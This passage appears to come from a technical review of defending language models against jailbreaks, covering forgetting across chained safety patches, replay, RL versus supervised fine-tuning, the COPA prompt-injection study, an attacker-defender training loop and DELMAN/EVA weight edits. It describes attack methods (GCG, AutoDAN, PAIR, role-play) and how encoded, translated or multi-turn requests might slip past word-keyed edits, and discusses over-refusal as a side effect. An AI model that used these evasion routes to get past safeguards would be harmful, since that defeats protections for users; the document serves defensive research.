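The old patch gets stronger if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and weaker if they conflict, which makes it negative. Training doesn't correct for the weakening unless the new loss includes the old data.

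A toy model with two weights shows the effect. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = w₁ + w₂ for role-play that asks about dangerous chemistry and s = w₁ for ordinary role-play. After a first patch sets both weights to 2, the model refuses the chemistry jailbreak 98% of the time and harmless role-play 88% of the time. The next patch targets another jailbreak, and its harmless examples include ordinary role-play with normal answers. With a step size of 1, each step on such an example lowers w₁ by the model's current probability of refusing it, so the first step takes w₁ from 2 to 1.12 and leaves w₂ unchanged.

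| Training data | Steps | Old jailbreak refused | Harmless role-play refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 98% | 88% |
| Harmless role-play only | 5 | 73% | 27% |
| Harmless role-play only | 50 | 14% | 2% |
| Harmless role-play and old jailbreak | 5 | 84% | 33% |
| Harmless role-play and old jailbreak | 50 | 96% | 6% |

The new examples are correct, since the model should not refuse ordinary role-play. But training on them also removed its refusal of the old jailbreak, because both behaviours shared w₁. The last two rows use replay, which adds the old jailbreak and its refusal to every training step. Replay raises w₂ while w₁ falls, so the model learns to tell the two prompts apart, though it learns the new behaviour a little more slowly. Without replay, longer training makes the forgetting worse.

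Old patches can also weaken when the gradients do not conflict. After thorough training on an old patch, g_old is close to zero and the formula above predicts no change. But the change in loss also includes a smaller term that depends on the square of the distance the weights move, and near a minimum of the old loss this term cannot be negative. If one later patch adds 0.01 to the old loss this way, the probability of a refusal drops from 98% to 97%, which few tests would detect. Forty such patches that move the weights in unrelated directions add 0.4 in total, and the probability falls to about 66%. Ten that move the weights in the same direction move them ten times as far, which adds a hundred times as much loss as one patch and lowers the probability to 36%. These figures assume that the loss has the same curvature throughout, which may not hold in real models.

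*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* cites a two-stage experiment in which safety declined more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. The earliest patches in a series are followed by the most training, so they are probably at the greatest risk of being weakened.

### Divergence predicts forgetting

Some ways of training a new behaviour disturb old ones less than others. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers, with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model generates its own answers, a judge or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The two methods reached similar performance on new tasks, but RL consistently caused less forgetting. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task.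 In a small image-classification experiment, RL and supervised training caused the same amount of forgetting at a given divergence. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far the new answers are from the old ones, and that RL causes less of it because it starts from answers the model already gives.

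*Retaining by Doing* (2025) offers an explanation based on the KL divergence, which supervised fine-tuning and RL minimise in opposite directions. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for leaving out anything in the target data, while RL penalises it for producing anything the target disfavours. In simulations with simple bell curves, RL forgot less when the starting model had several clusters of answers, even though it can move probability quickly from one cluster to another, which might be expected to cause more forgetting. When the starting model had a single cluster, supervised training could forget less. The paper argues that language models are more like the case with several clusters.

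A jailbreak patch unavoidably causes some divergence on the new task, because the model has to stop answering. If the released model already refuses the prompt with probability ρ, the closest model that always refuses has a divergence of −ln ρ from it. This is 1.6 when the released model refuses one time in five and 4.6 when it refuses one time in a hundred, so a patch has to change the model more when the jailbreak almost always works. Refusals in unfamiliar wording add to the divergence, so it makes sense to train on refusals the model might have written itself. Wang and colleagues did something close to this by using refusals written by the model from which they fine-tuned their defended model. Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Retaining by Doing* studied a series of jailbreak patches.

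LoRA limits the form of the update, which can also reduce damage. In the AdaptiveGuard study, the guard classified ordinary prompts better after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. But fine-tuning with LoRA can still erode safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) cites research in which malicious fine-tuning with LoRA weakened a model's refusals, and other research in which around 100 malicious examples were enough to break a model's safety constraints.

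### Training an attacker and a defender in turn

Wang and colleagues tested fine-tuning against an attacker that also learns. The attacker was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model given strategies that GPT-4o had extracted from ten jailbreak papers. The defender, RR, was a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had already hardened against attack.

In each cycle, the attacker tried to obtain harmful answers to 4,000 requests, revised its failures for up to five rounds, and trained on its successes. The defender then trained to refuse the prompts that had worked. Wang and colleagues ran two cycles. They measured the ASR on 100 other requests and counted a request as broken if any of eight prompts succeeded:

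| Stage | ASR |
|---|---|
| Original defender, initial attacker | 55% |
| Original defender, attacker after its first training | 73% |
| Defender after its first update, same attacker | 4% |
| Same defender, attacker after its second training | 9% |
| Defender after its second update, same attacker | 7% |

The first update greatly reduced the attacker's success, and retraining the attacker restored little of it. Before that update, the most common successful strategies were fictional scenarios and role-play. In the second cycle, they made up less than 5% of successes, and the attacker relied more on neutral technical language and indirect questions. With 100 requests, the difference between 9% and 7% is too small to mean much. The final figure also makes the defense look somewhat better than it is, because the attacker did not train against the second defender.

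The patches were less effective against an outside attack that uses random search. This attack succeeded every time against the original defender, 96% of the time after one update and 38% after two. The patches therefore gave some protection against attacks that had not been used to produce them, but the first update made little difference to this one.

For the second update, Wang and colleagues went back to the original defender and trained it on all the successful jailbreaks collected so far, instead of continuing from the first update. They did this to limit forgetting. Average accuracy on eleven tests of other abilities was 56.2% before any update and 56.3% after both, which looks like no damage at all. The average hides some large changes:

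| Test | Original | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.4% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 57.2% | 51.2% | 50.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 60.1% | 54.0% | 54.1% |
| Programming from descriptions (HumanEval) | 28.7% | 38.4% | 42.7% |
| Hate-speech detection (ToxiGen) | 41.7% | 50.4% | 52.6% |

Scores on three abilities fell by six or seven points, but gains elsewhere offset these losses. Nearly all of the loss came with the first update. This is consistent with starting each version from the same original, since the second version does not inherit the first one's damage. But the researchers did not train a comparison model that continued from the first update, so it is unclear how much restarting helped. They also ran only two cycles, and warn that more could still cause forgetting.

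The study does not measure over-refusal. Wang and colleagues tried to prevent it by adding XSTest, the set of safe prompts that look harmful, to the training data. That is a reasonable use of XSTest, but the same prompts can no longer test for over-refusal.

### Learning nine attacks in sequence

Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, ran a longer series of patches, starting each from the previously patched model. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input, such as a web page or email, so that the model follows them instead of its developer's or user's instructions. In a jailbreak the user usually wants something the model should refuse, whereas in a prompt injection the user may be the victim and the inserted instruction may look harmless. The best response is often to ignore the instruction and carry on with the user's task, and refusing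 would be a different kind of failure. The mechanics of forgetting are the same, but the numbers do not transfer directly to jailbreaks.

Llama-3.1-8B was first trained on 102 examples of general cybersecurity safety, then on nine kinds of injection in order of increasing complexity, with 30 training updates for each kind. The base weights stayed frozen, and a single LoRA adapter was trained on the whole sequence.

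COPA trains the adapter with an RL method called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and a judge gives each one a score of 1 if it is safe and 0 if not. GRPO then turns the scores into advantages:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three of four answers are safe, each safe one has an advantage of about +0.58 and the unsafe one has −1.73, so training makes the unsafe answer less likely. If all four are safe, the advantages are zero, so an attack that the model already handles reliably barely changes the weights, apart from the effect of a divergence penalty that keeps the model near its version from before the nine attacks.

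Replay is the other half of the method. COPA keeps a buffer of 60 examples, each with a prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe answer, and calculates a margin for each:

m = log p(safe answer) − log p(unsafe answer)

It then picks old examples with probability proportional to e^(−m/τ), where τ controls how strongly it favours the difficult ones. With τ = 1 and three examples whose margins are 4, 1 and −1, the chances are about 1%, 12% and 88%, so most of the training repeats the attack that the model is failing. COPA recalculates the margins before each new attack because training on the previous one may have weakened an old defence.

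| Version | ASR | Backward transfer | Average success of the defence across all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, prioritised replay | 3.5% | +2.8 points | 85.0% |
| GRPO, uniform replay | 16.3% | +0.3 points | 60.0% |
| DPO instead of GRPO | 33.5% | −23.1 points | 62.6% |

Backward transfer is the average forgetting from the regression matrix, with the sign reversed. The DPO figure therefore means that the ASR of earlier attacks rose by an average of 23 points after the training rounds that targeted them. DPO learns from fixed pairs of good and bad answers and generates no new ones during training. The result agrees with the findings on RL and forgetting, and also shows that replay alone does not guarantee retention.

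Prioritised replay defended much better than uniform replay, though neither ended with net forgetting. Uniform replay had low defence success during the sequence. Sood and colleagues did not report a version without replay, so it is unknown how much replay itself contributed. They also used only one order of attacks, which may matter given the earlier evidence on ordering. On two other base models, backward transfer ranged from slightly negative (−5.2 points at worst) to slightly positive.

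General ability seemed unharmed. The defended model scored 31% on the GPQA science exam, and the undefended model scored 30%. But guessing on the exam's four-option questions would score 25%, so the score had little room to fall, and a stronger model would give a better test.

### Training on one item at a time

Much of fine-tuning's reputation for causing forgetting comes from research on editing facts, where it usually serves as a weak baseline. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier researchers used fine-tuning badly. They trained the model on one fact until it was fully learned, then moved on to the next and never went back. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole data set several times and averages the gradient over a small batch at each step.

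To separate these differences, Yang, Tang and colleagues first kept a batch size of one and changed only the order. They taught each model 1,000 new facts with FT-M, a method that trains a small part of the model directly, and with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA. The share of facts each model could reproduce at the end was:

| Model and method | One fact at a time | Repeated passes over all facts |
|---|---|---|
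| Llama-3-8B, FT-M | 75.3% | 99.7% |
| Mistral-7B, FT-M | 41.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FT-M | 58.7% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, AdaLoRA | 3.8% | 90.5% |
| Mistral-7B, AdaLoRA | 2.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdaLoRA | 3.4% | 90.6% |

For these two methods, then, most of the failure came from the order of training. But two other fine-tuning methods learned almost nothing in either order. One of them, RoseLoRA, allows so few weights to change that Llama kept its general ability, at 57%, but learned at most 1% of the facts.

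The researchers also divided the 1,000 facts into five equal groups, trained Llama on them with FT-M, and tested every group after training finished. When trained on one fact at a time, the model retained 51% of the first group, 71% of the second, 76% of the third, 86% of the fourth and 96% of the fifth, as one would expect if later training overwrites earlier training. When trained with five passes over all the facts together, it retained at least 97% of every group.

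Repeated passes did not restore general ability. Llama averaged 57.3% on five general tests before any editing. With FT-M, it averaged 28.3% after training one fact at a time and 39.3% after repeated passes. Mistral's average was slightly lower with repeated passes than with training one fact at a time. Increasing the batch size helped more, because a gradient from one example is noisy and averaging over several cancels some of the weight changes unrelated to the facts. With larger batches, FT-M overtook AdaLoRA on general ability, so LoRA's advantage had depended partly on the noisy training.

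Their final method, LocFT-BF, trains in batches over repeated passes and changes only one chosen location, often the matrix W₂ of a single later layer. After training on 3,000 facts, Llama reproduced 99% of them and had a general score of 57.0%. A 72-billion-parameter model learned 100,000 facts with 99.8% success, while its general score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%. Presenting the paper at the ICLR conference, Yang (2026) said the earlier literature had used the wrong pipeline and reached the wrong conclusion.

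These results are impressive, but a jailbreak patch has to work even when an attacker rewords the jailbreak. The 72-billion-parameter model gave the new fact in response to only 58% of reworded questions. Yang, Tang and colleagues expect more varied training examples to help, which is also the reason for generating variants of a jailbreak. The best layers to change may differ too, since later layers suited facts, while LED had to change early and middle layers to improve refusals.

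The experiments also had every fact available from the start, whereas a developer receives patches over weeks or months. The developer may train properly on a thousand examples for each patch, in batches and over several passes, but chained fine-tuning still finishes one patch before starting the next. At the level of patches, this is the procedure that retained only half of the first group. Yang, Tang and colleagues recommend adding each new edit to a cumulative data set and fine-tuning again, or collecting a few edits first when some delay is acceptable. Their results therefore support fine-tuning on pooled data but provide little evidence in favour of chained fine-tuning.

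### The price of each remedy

*Unforgotten Safety* reports that continual-learning methods, which aim to limit forgetting, can reduce the loss of safety when a model is fine-tuned for other purposes. For a series of patches, the main options are replay, a divergence penalty, a separate adapter for each patch, and retraining from the released model on all the patch data.

Replay adds little computation because the developer can fix how many old examples each run includes, but a small buffer may not cover every patch well. If forty patches share a buffer the size of COPA's, each has an average of one or two examples, and a patch for a jailbreak with many variants may need more. The developer can enlarge the buffer or favour difficult examples, as COPA does, though favouring them leaves less practice for examples whose margins look safe.

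A divergence penalty needs only harmless text and the released model's probabilities for it, not old jailbreaks. Calculating those probabilities takes an extra pass through the released model, which a developer using LoRA can run by switching the adapter off. The penalty protects only the kinds of behaviour that appear in the text. If β is too high, the patch doesn't work, much as RoseLoRA preserved the model by learning very little. If the penalty measures divergence from the previous version, the model can drift a little further with every patch. Using the released model as the reference limits the total drift but cannot protect earlier patches, because the released model lacks them.

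The developer can train a new adapter for each patch and freeze the old ones, so that no gradient update can overwrite an old patch. If the model adds all the adapters together, it computes with W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + …, and the newest adapter can still counteract an older one. If it uses one adapter at a time, the system has to recognise which jailbreak a prompt contains, and a wrong choice leaves the relevant patch switched off. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Sood and colleagues tested separate adapters for each patch. Repeatedly training a single learned prefix can also cause forgetting, even though the model's weights stay fixed.

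Pooled retraining addresses the chain directly. If D₁ to Dₙ are the data for n patches, the two procedures are

chained: θₙ = Train(θₙ₋₁, Dₙ)

pooled: θₙ = Train(θ₀, D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

Every pooled version is trained directly from the released weights θ₀, so errors from version 12 do not pass into version 13. Some drift remains, because learning forty patches will probably move the weights further from θ₀ than learning two. Each run also produces new weights, which may handle an old jailbreak worse than the previous version did even though the training set included data for that jailbreak, so the developer still has to run the whole regression suite.

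The price is repeated processing of the same data. If each patch has 1,000 examples, one pass over the data at every update requires:

| Procedure | Fortieth update | All forty updates |
|---|---|---|
| Chained, new data only | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Chained, with 1,000 replayed examples | 2,000 | 79,000 |
| Pooled retraining | 40,000 | 820,000 |

If each run included 20,000 harmless examples, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, pooled retraining would process about twice as many examples as the simplest chain, 1.62 million compared with 840,000. The table shows a ratio of about twenty because it leaves out the harmless examples, which every procedure needs. The gap would widen slowly as patches accumulated. For a small model, this seems a modest amount of extra training to avoid chained drift. For a very large model, even a single run may take too long to be an emergency response.

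Collecting patches before retraining reduces the total amount of training. If the developer waits for five patches at a time, the forty patches take eight pooled runs and 180,000 jailbreak examples instead of 820,000. The delay leaves some jailbreaks open for longer, unless the developer blocks them in the meantime with a temporary patch outside the weights or a quick chained update. Any damage from a chained update doesn't carry over to the next pooled run, because that run starts from θ₀ again.

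## Patching by editing a few weights directly

Direct model editing replaces the many small steps of fine-tuning with a formula. Researchers devised the method to correct facts in language models, and two papers, DELMAN and its extension EVA, use it against jailbreaks.

### Feed-forward layers as a store of keys and values

The view of these layers as lookup tables comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which proposed that the values promote the words likely to come next. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) then looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. They gave it prompts about facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in, added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, and restored the original internal vectors one at a time.

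Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model accounted for most of this effect, and attention accounted for little of it.

Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), assumes that the matrix W₂ in one of these layers stores the fact. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a key for "Space Needle" and a value that leads to "Paris". A token's vector depends on the text before it, so ROME averages the key over 50 random openings. It finds the value by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen, until the model answers "Paris". A divergence penalty on a prompt of the form "Space Needle is a" helps preserve the model's general representation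 of the subject. ROME then changes W₂ so that it returns exactly this value for the key, while changing its outputs for the old keys as little as possible.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor, MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. After MEMIT edited 10,000 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time, and 89.7% when the question was reworded.

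### The formula and one worked edit

MEMIT treats W, the current W₂, as the matrix that best maps all the old keys to their values. The new matrix W′ should still do this well and should also map the new keys to their new values. Minimising the sum of the squared errors gives

W′ = W + R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The symbols mean the following:

- K is a matrix with one column for each key in the edit.
- R = V − WK, where V holds the target values, so R is the gap between what the layer should return and what it returns now.
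- C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. It is λ times the average of k kᵀ over a sample of text, where λ sets how much old knowledge counts.
- The sign ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse.

To derive the formula, let K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and let C = K₀K₀ᵀ. The best fit to the old pairs satisfies WC = V₀K₀ᵀ, and the best fit to all the pairs satisfies W′(C + KKᵀ) = V₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ. Subtracting W(C + KKᵀ) from both sides of the second equation leaves (W′ − W)(C + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ. The old keys and values now appear only in C. Nobody knows exactly what training stored in the layer, but a developer can estimate C by running Wikipedia text through the model. At MEMIT's typical setting of λ = 15,000, old knowledge has the same weight as 15,000 average keys.

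For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, with W = [1, 0] and C = diag(100, 1), a matrix with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Ordinary text uses the first input heavily and the second very little. The table shows two edits, each starting from this W.

| | Key (0, 1), target 1 | Key (1, 0), target 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output before the edit | 0 | 1 |
| R | 1 | −1 |
| C + KKᵀ | diag(100, 2) | diag(101, 1) |
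| W′ | [1, 0.5] | [0.99, 0] |
| Output after the edit | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Share of the requested change | 50% | 1% |

The first edit makes half the requested change. The second makes only about 1% of it, because the model's existing knowledge depends on that input. For a single key k, the fraction of the requested change that an edit makes is s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k is large if ordinary text rarely uses the key's direction. Here s is 1 for the first edit and 0.01 for the second.

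ROME would make both changes in full. Its second edit would give W′ = [0, 0], erasing the weight on the input that old knowledge uses most. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires W′ to produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT treats any deviation from it as one more error to trade off against the others. As a result, some of MEMIT's edits take hold only partly, as *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found when it compared the two methods on facts.

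MEMIT's protection also weakens when many edits share a direction. If 100 edits all have the key (1, 0) and the target 0, KKᵀ adds 100 to the first entry of C, and the formula makes half the change. With a single edit, it adds 1 and makes 1% of the change. Jailbreak patches may well have this problem, since they map many related words to the same refusal.

### From facts to refusals

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, put a harmful word in the place of the fact's subject and a refusal in the place of the new fact. Their method has five steps:

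1. GPT-4 picks out the word or phrase that makes each request harmful, such as "bomb".
2. GPT-4 writes five passages of 15 to 30 words that use the word in different contexts.
3. The model reads the passages, and the average of the vectors k at the word becomes its key.
4. Gradient descent finds a value v that makes the model refuse the request.
5. The formula writes all the keys and values into W₂.

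The loss in the fourth step is

L(v) = −log p_v(refusal | harmful request) + β · D_v("What is X?")

Here p_v is the model's probability of refusing when v replaces the layer's output at the harmful word X. D_v is the divergence between the model with this replacement and the original model on a neutral question about X. The penalty on D_v is meant to keep the model able to explain, for example, what a bomb is.

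DELMAN takes its layers and most of its settings from fact editing. Its 25 steps of gradient descent, β = 0.0625 and λ = 15,000 match the MEMIT settings for GPT-J listed in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024). In Llama-2-7B, DELMAN changes W₂ in layers 7 and 8. Those two matrices hold about 90 million numbers, or 1.3% of the model, and the formula generally changes nearly all of them, so the edit is not limited to a few neurons.

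The edit used 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Wang, Weng and colleagues then ran three attacks on HarmBench and three other sets. GCG appends a computer-optimised string to the request, AutoDAN evolves a readable prompt to go with it, and PAIR rewrites the request. The average attack success rate, scored by HarmBench's classifier, fell from 23.2% to 0.1% on Llama 2 and from 82.1% to 6.8% on Vicuna, a model with weaker safety training. The HarmBench test reused the requests from the edit, but the rate was similarly low on the other three sets.

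*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, applied the method to three more text models and to models that also read images. These models turn an image into a sequence of vectors called image tokens. EVA finds the image token that receives the most attention from the harmful word and also edits that token's key. For Llama 2 and Vicuna, EVA's text results are identical to DELMAN's, so they are not a second test.

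### What the design choices did

EVA maps every harmful word to one refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." When Wang, Qiu and colleagues instead used refusals that explained what was wrong with each request, the patch was much weaker. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG's average attack success rate was 54.5% before the edit, 21.25% with specific refusals and 0.75% with the universal one. The model scored only slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, with specific refusals (7.51) than with the universal one (7.44). The universal refusal also worked better on InternVL3.5-8B, a model that reads images, where the attack success rate was 4%, compared with 16.3% for specific refusals.

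The researchers suggest that a small edit has too little capacity to produce many different refusals. The formula supports this, since values that all point towards one refusal reinforce each other, while values pointing in different directions partly cancel where the keys overlap. The drawback for users is a curt refusal with no explanation. A developer who wants helpful refusals would have to accept a much weaker patch or add them some other way.

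The choice of words had a different effect. The table, which covers only Llama 2, combines EVA's comparison of models that pick the words with an experiment from DELMAN's appendix. In that experiment, the researchers edited an ordinary word, the third from the end of each request.

| Source of the edited words | Overlap with GPT-4o's choice | Average GCG ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 43% | 6.89 |
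| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.25% | 6.31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.3% | 0.5% | 6.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 54.5% | 1.75% | 5.39 |
| Third word from the end | – | 1.5% | 5.09 |

Poorly chosen words mainly damaged the model and hardly weakened the defence. An edit tied to ordinary words stopped nearly as many attacks, which casts doubt on the explanation that the edit works by finding the harmful concept. Ordinary words may work because they recur in the test requests. Alternatively, mapping 200 keys to one refusal may make the whole model more likely to refuse, with the choice of harmful words mostly keeping those refusals out of normal conversation. Wang, Weng and colleagues suggest something close to this last point, attributing the damage to ordinary words also appearing in harmless prompts.

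The image results show most clearly why a patch shouldn't be judged by its ASR alone. On InternVL3.5-8B, editing one image token cut the ASR on a set of image-based attacks from 48% to 3% and barely changed the score on MM-Vet-v2, a general test of image understanding (69.1 before, 69.3 after). Editing two tokens cut the ASR to 1% but lowered the general score to 45.4, and editing three cut them to zero and 19.7. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, editing a randomly chosen token cut the ASR to zero but lowered the general score from 56.9 to 10.4. Choosing the token by attention also cut the ASR to zero, but lowered the score only to 55.5.

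Wang, Qiu and colleagues compared three ways of measuring the divergence in the penalty. On Vicuna, the ASR stayed between 6.8% and 7.3% with all three. They did not test leaving the penalty out, so its contribution is unknown.

### Transfer between categories, and fresh attacks

Both papers tested whether a patch for one kind of harm also protects against others. They edited a model using one of HarmBench's six categories of harm at a time and then attacked it in all six. In many cases, the ASR also fell in categories that the edit had not used. For instance, editing Llama 2 on chemical and biological requests lowered the ASR in the general-harm and misinformation categories.

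To explain this, the researchers plotted the keys of harmful words in two dimensions and found that the categories overlapped heavily. If the keys are close together, an edit to one will change the output for the others. But a layer's keys have thousands of dimensions (11,008 in Llama-2-7B), and keys that overlap in a two-dimensional plot can be far apart in the full space. A general shift towards refusing would also look like transfer, and the experiment with ordinary words makes such a shift hard to rule out.

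EVA also includes adaptive attacks. Wang, Qiu and colleagues first replayed prompts generated against the original model, then ran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR again on the edited one with the same settings. These are the average ASRs across the four sets of requests:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit, old prompts | After the edit, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
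| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The edit held up well on the two Llama models, which were also the hardest to attack beforehand. On Qwen, replayed prompts rarely succeeded after the edit, but new ones succeeded more than nine times as often, and AutoDAN reached 23% on one set of requests. An attack that optimises an image directly recovered by a similar amount on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its success rate fell from 63.5% before the edit to zero, then rose to 12.5%.

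Even these new prompts were generated by running GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR as usual, without any knowledge of the edit. None of the three methods was adapted to exploit the patch's dependence on particular words. The figures are therefore best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

### Requests that lack the harmful word

In steps one to four, DELMAN calculates its edit from a plain harmful request and its harmful word, without using the newly discovered jailbreak. The patch therefore cannot overfit to the jailbreak's wording. However, two reports of different jailbreaks with the same harmful request would lead to the same patch. If the second jailbreak gets past that patch, the developer has nothing further to edit with this method.

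Wang, Qiu and colleagues defend the design by arguing that every attack has to refer to a harmful concept somehow, and that the model's internal representation of the concept stays much the same however the attacker disguises it. Results for PAIR give this some support. PAIR can reword a request and GCG leaves it intact, yet both succeeded about 8% of the time on average against the edited Vicuna.

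But the same paper explains jailbreaks as attacks that shift the internal vectors of harmful concepts into a region the model treats as harmless. It takes this explanation from *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which analysed seven jailbreak methods. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* also found that its own defence, which acts on these vectors, had the greatest impact in the low and middle layers, roughly where DELMAN edits. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because if a jailbreak moves the vector for "bomb", the key the model produces during the attack will differ from the average over five ordinary passages.

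In the worked example, the first edit raises the layer's output for any key by 0.5 times the key's second entry. A request with the key (0, 1) therefore gets the full effect of the edit, one with (0.9, 0.2) gets a fifth of it, and one with (1, 0) gets none. DELMAN's results suggest that GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR leave enough of the original key in place for the edit to work, but other disguises might not.

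Neither paper tests encoded, translated or multi-turn requests, three kinds that Peng and colleagues included in their benchmark. They would probably fail in different ways:

- In an encoded request, the model reads fragments of code whose keys may have little in common with the word's. If it writes out the decoded word in its answer, the edited key could appear at that point, but by then the model has already begun to comply.
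- Translation might be less of a problem, provided that the model represents a word and its translation similarly by layer 7 or 8. With a language the model knows poorly, that seems doubtful.
- Over several turns, a user can lead up to a subject without naming it, so the harmful word may first appear in the model's own text.

The closest evidence comes from images, where the harmful content can sit outside the text. Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested an edit based on text alone against attacks that combine a harmful picture with writing inside the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, this edit only reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 37% to 33%, whereas adding the image token's key reduced it to 13%. The text-only edit did better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B (51% to 22%) and InternVL3.5-8B (48% to 9%). It also worked against requests written in an image, reducing LLaVA's ASR on HarmBench from 33% to 5%.

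In a further experiment, the researchers calculated the edit on Qwen2.5-VL from images that contained only writing. The attack success rate fell from 40% to zero for written attacks, but only from 11% to 10% for harmful pictures. The edit did not simply make the model ignore images, which suggests it was precise, but it left the model almost as exposed as before to harmful content in a form the edit had not covered.

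A developer could adapt the method by averaging keys over the reported jailbreak and its variants instead of ordinary passages, so that the keys come from the situation in which the model fails. Neither paper tried this, and it is an open question whether those keys would still be distinct enough from harmless ones.

### Harmless uses of the same words

A patch tied to specific words risks over-refusal. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of defence, which stores rules about past attacks. That defence refused up to 9.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, mostly because its classifier mislabelled phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks.

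Word order makes this harder for an edit. A token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so if "bomb" comes early in a sentence, its key is the same whether the user goes on to ask for instructions or for a history lesson. The edited layer returns the same value in both cases, and later layers have to distinguish the two requests.

The "What is X?" penalty is meant to favor a value that makes the model refuse the harmful request but still answer the harmless question, but its weight is low. Suppose the original model refuses "What is X?" once in a thousand times. A model that always refused it would have a divergence of 6.9 from the original, and with β = 0.0625 this adds only 0.43 to the loss. Raising the probability of refusing the harmful request from 65% to 100% would lower the loss by the same amount. If gradient descent finds no value that separates the two prompts, the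 penalty does little to prevent the model from refusing both. The neutral question also covers only one kind of harmless use. A model might still define "kill" correctly but refuse to help a programmer stop a frozen program. EVA measures the penalty on harmless inputs from a data set, which may cover more uses.

Neither paper reports results on a dedicated over-refusal test, in the main text or in DELMAN's appendices. They rely on MT-Bench and seven standard language tasks. EVA's MT-Bench scores fell by 0.34 to 0.58 points on four of the five text models and rose slightly on Vicuna. These changes are fairly small, but MT-Bench does not separate refusals from poor answers, and few of its questions sound harmful.

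Results from other defences show how much such tests can miss. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused on average fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, but their refusal rates on XSTest were 8 and 16 percentage points higher than the undefended model's. DELMAN and EVA might do better or worse. Running XSTest on an edited model would take little effort, as would running OKTest, a set of 300 harmless prompts with the same purpose, described in *TERM* (2026).

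### Edits that target refusal instead of words

Other researchers edit the mechanism that controls refusal. In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate two directions in each layer's vectors, one indicating whether the model is going to answer and the other whether the input is safe. The two directions were nearly at right angles, which means that whether the model answers is largely independent of whether it classifies the input as safe. The model can therefore answer a request it has classified as harmful or refuse one it has classified as harmless.

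*LLM-VA* uses a formula to change the weights so that the direction for answering a request lines up with the direction for judging it safe. Whether the model answers then depends on its safety judgement. This addresses both jailbreaks and over-refusal, and it needs no list of words. It cannot help when a jailbreak corrupts the safety judgement itself, because the model would then classify the harmful request as safe and answer it. It is also closer to a general repair than to a patch for one new attack, and it isn't clear what a developer would do when a second attack appears.

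Some methods work on individual neurons. *EVA* cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that a sparse set of components governs safety behaviour and that patching a small fraction of key neurons can be enough to restore it. *DeTAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) targets the attention mechanism instead. The paper compares its method with other defences on over-refusal data sets, a kind of test that DELMAN and EVA lack.

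No one seems to have independently replicated DELMAN or EVA so far, although *EVA*'s researchers have opened a public code repository. The edited models all have between seven and eight billion parameters. Wang, Weng and colleagues say they have not tested larger models or specialised ones, such as medical or legal models. They also have not tested whether repeated edits remain stable over the long term, since they tried only four in a row. A medical model would be particularly hard to patch with a method that depends on words, because doctors and pharmacists use many of the same words as a poisoner.

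## What happens after many edits

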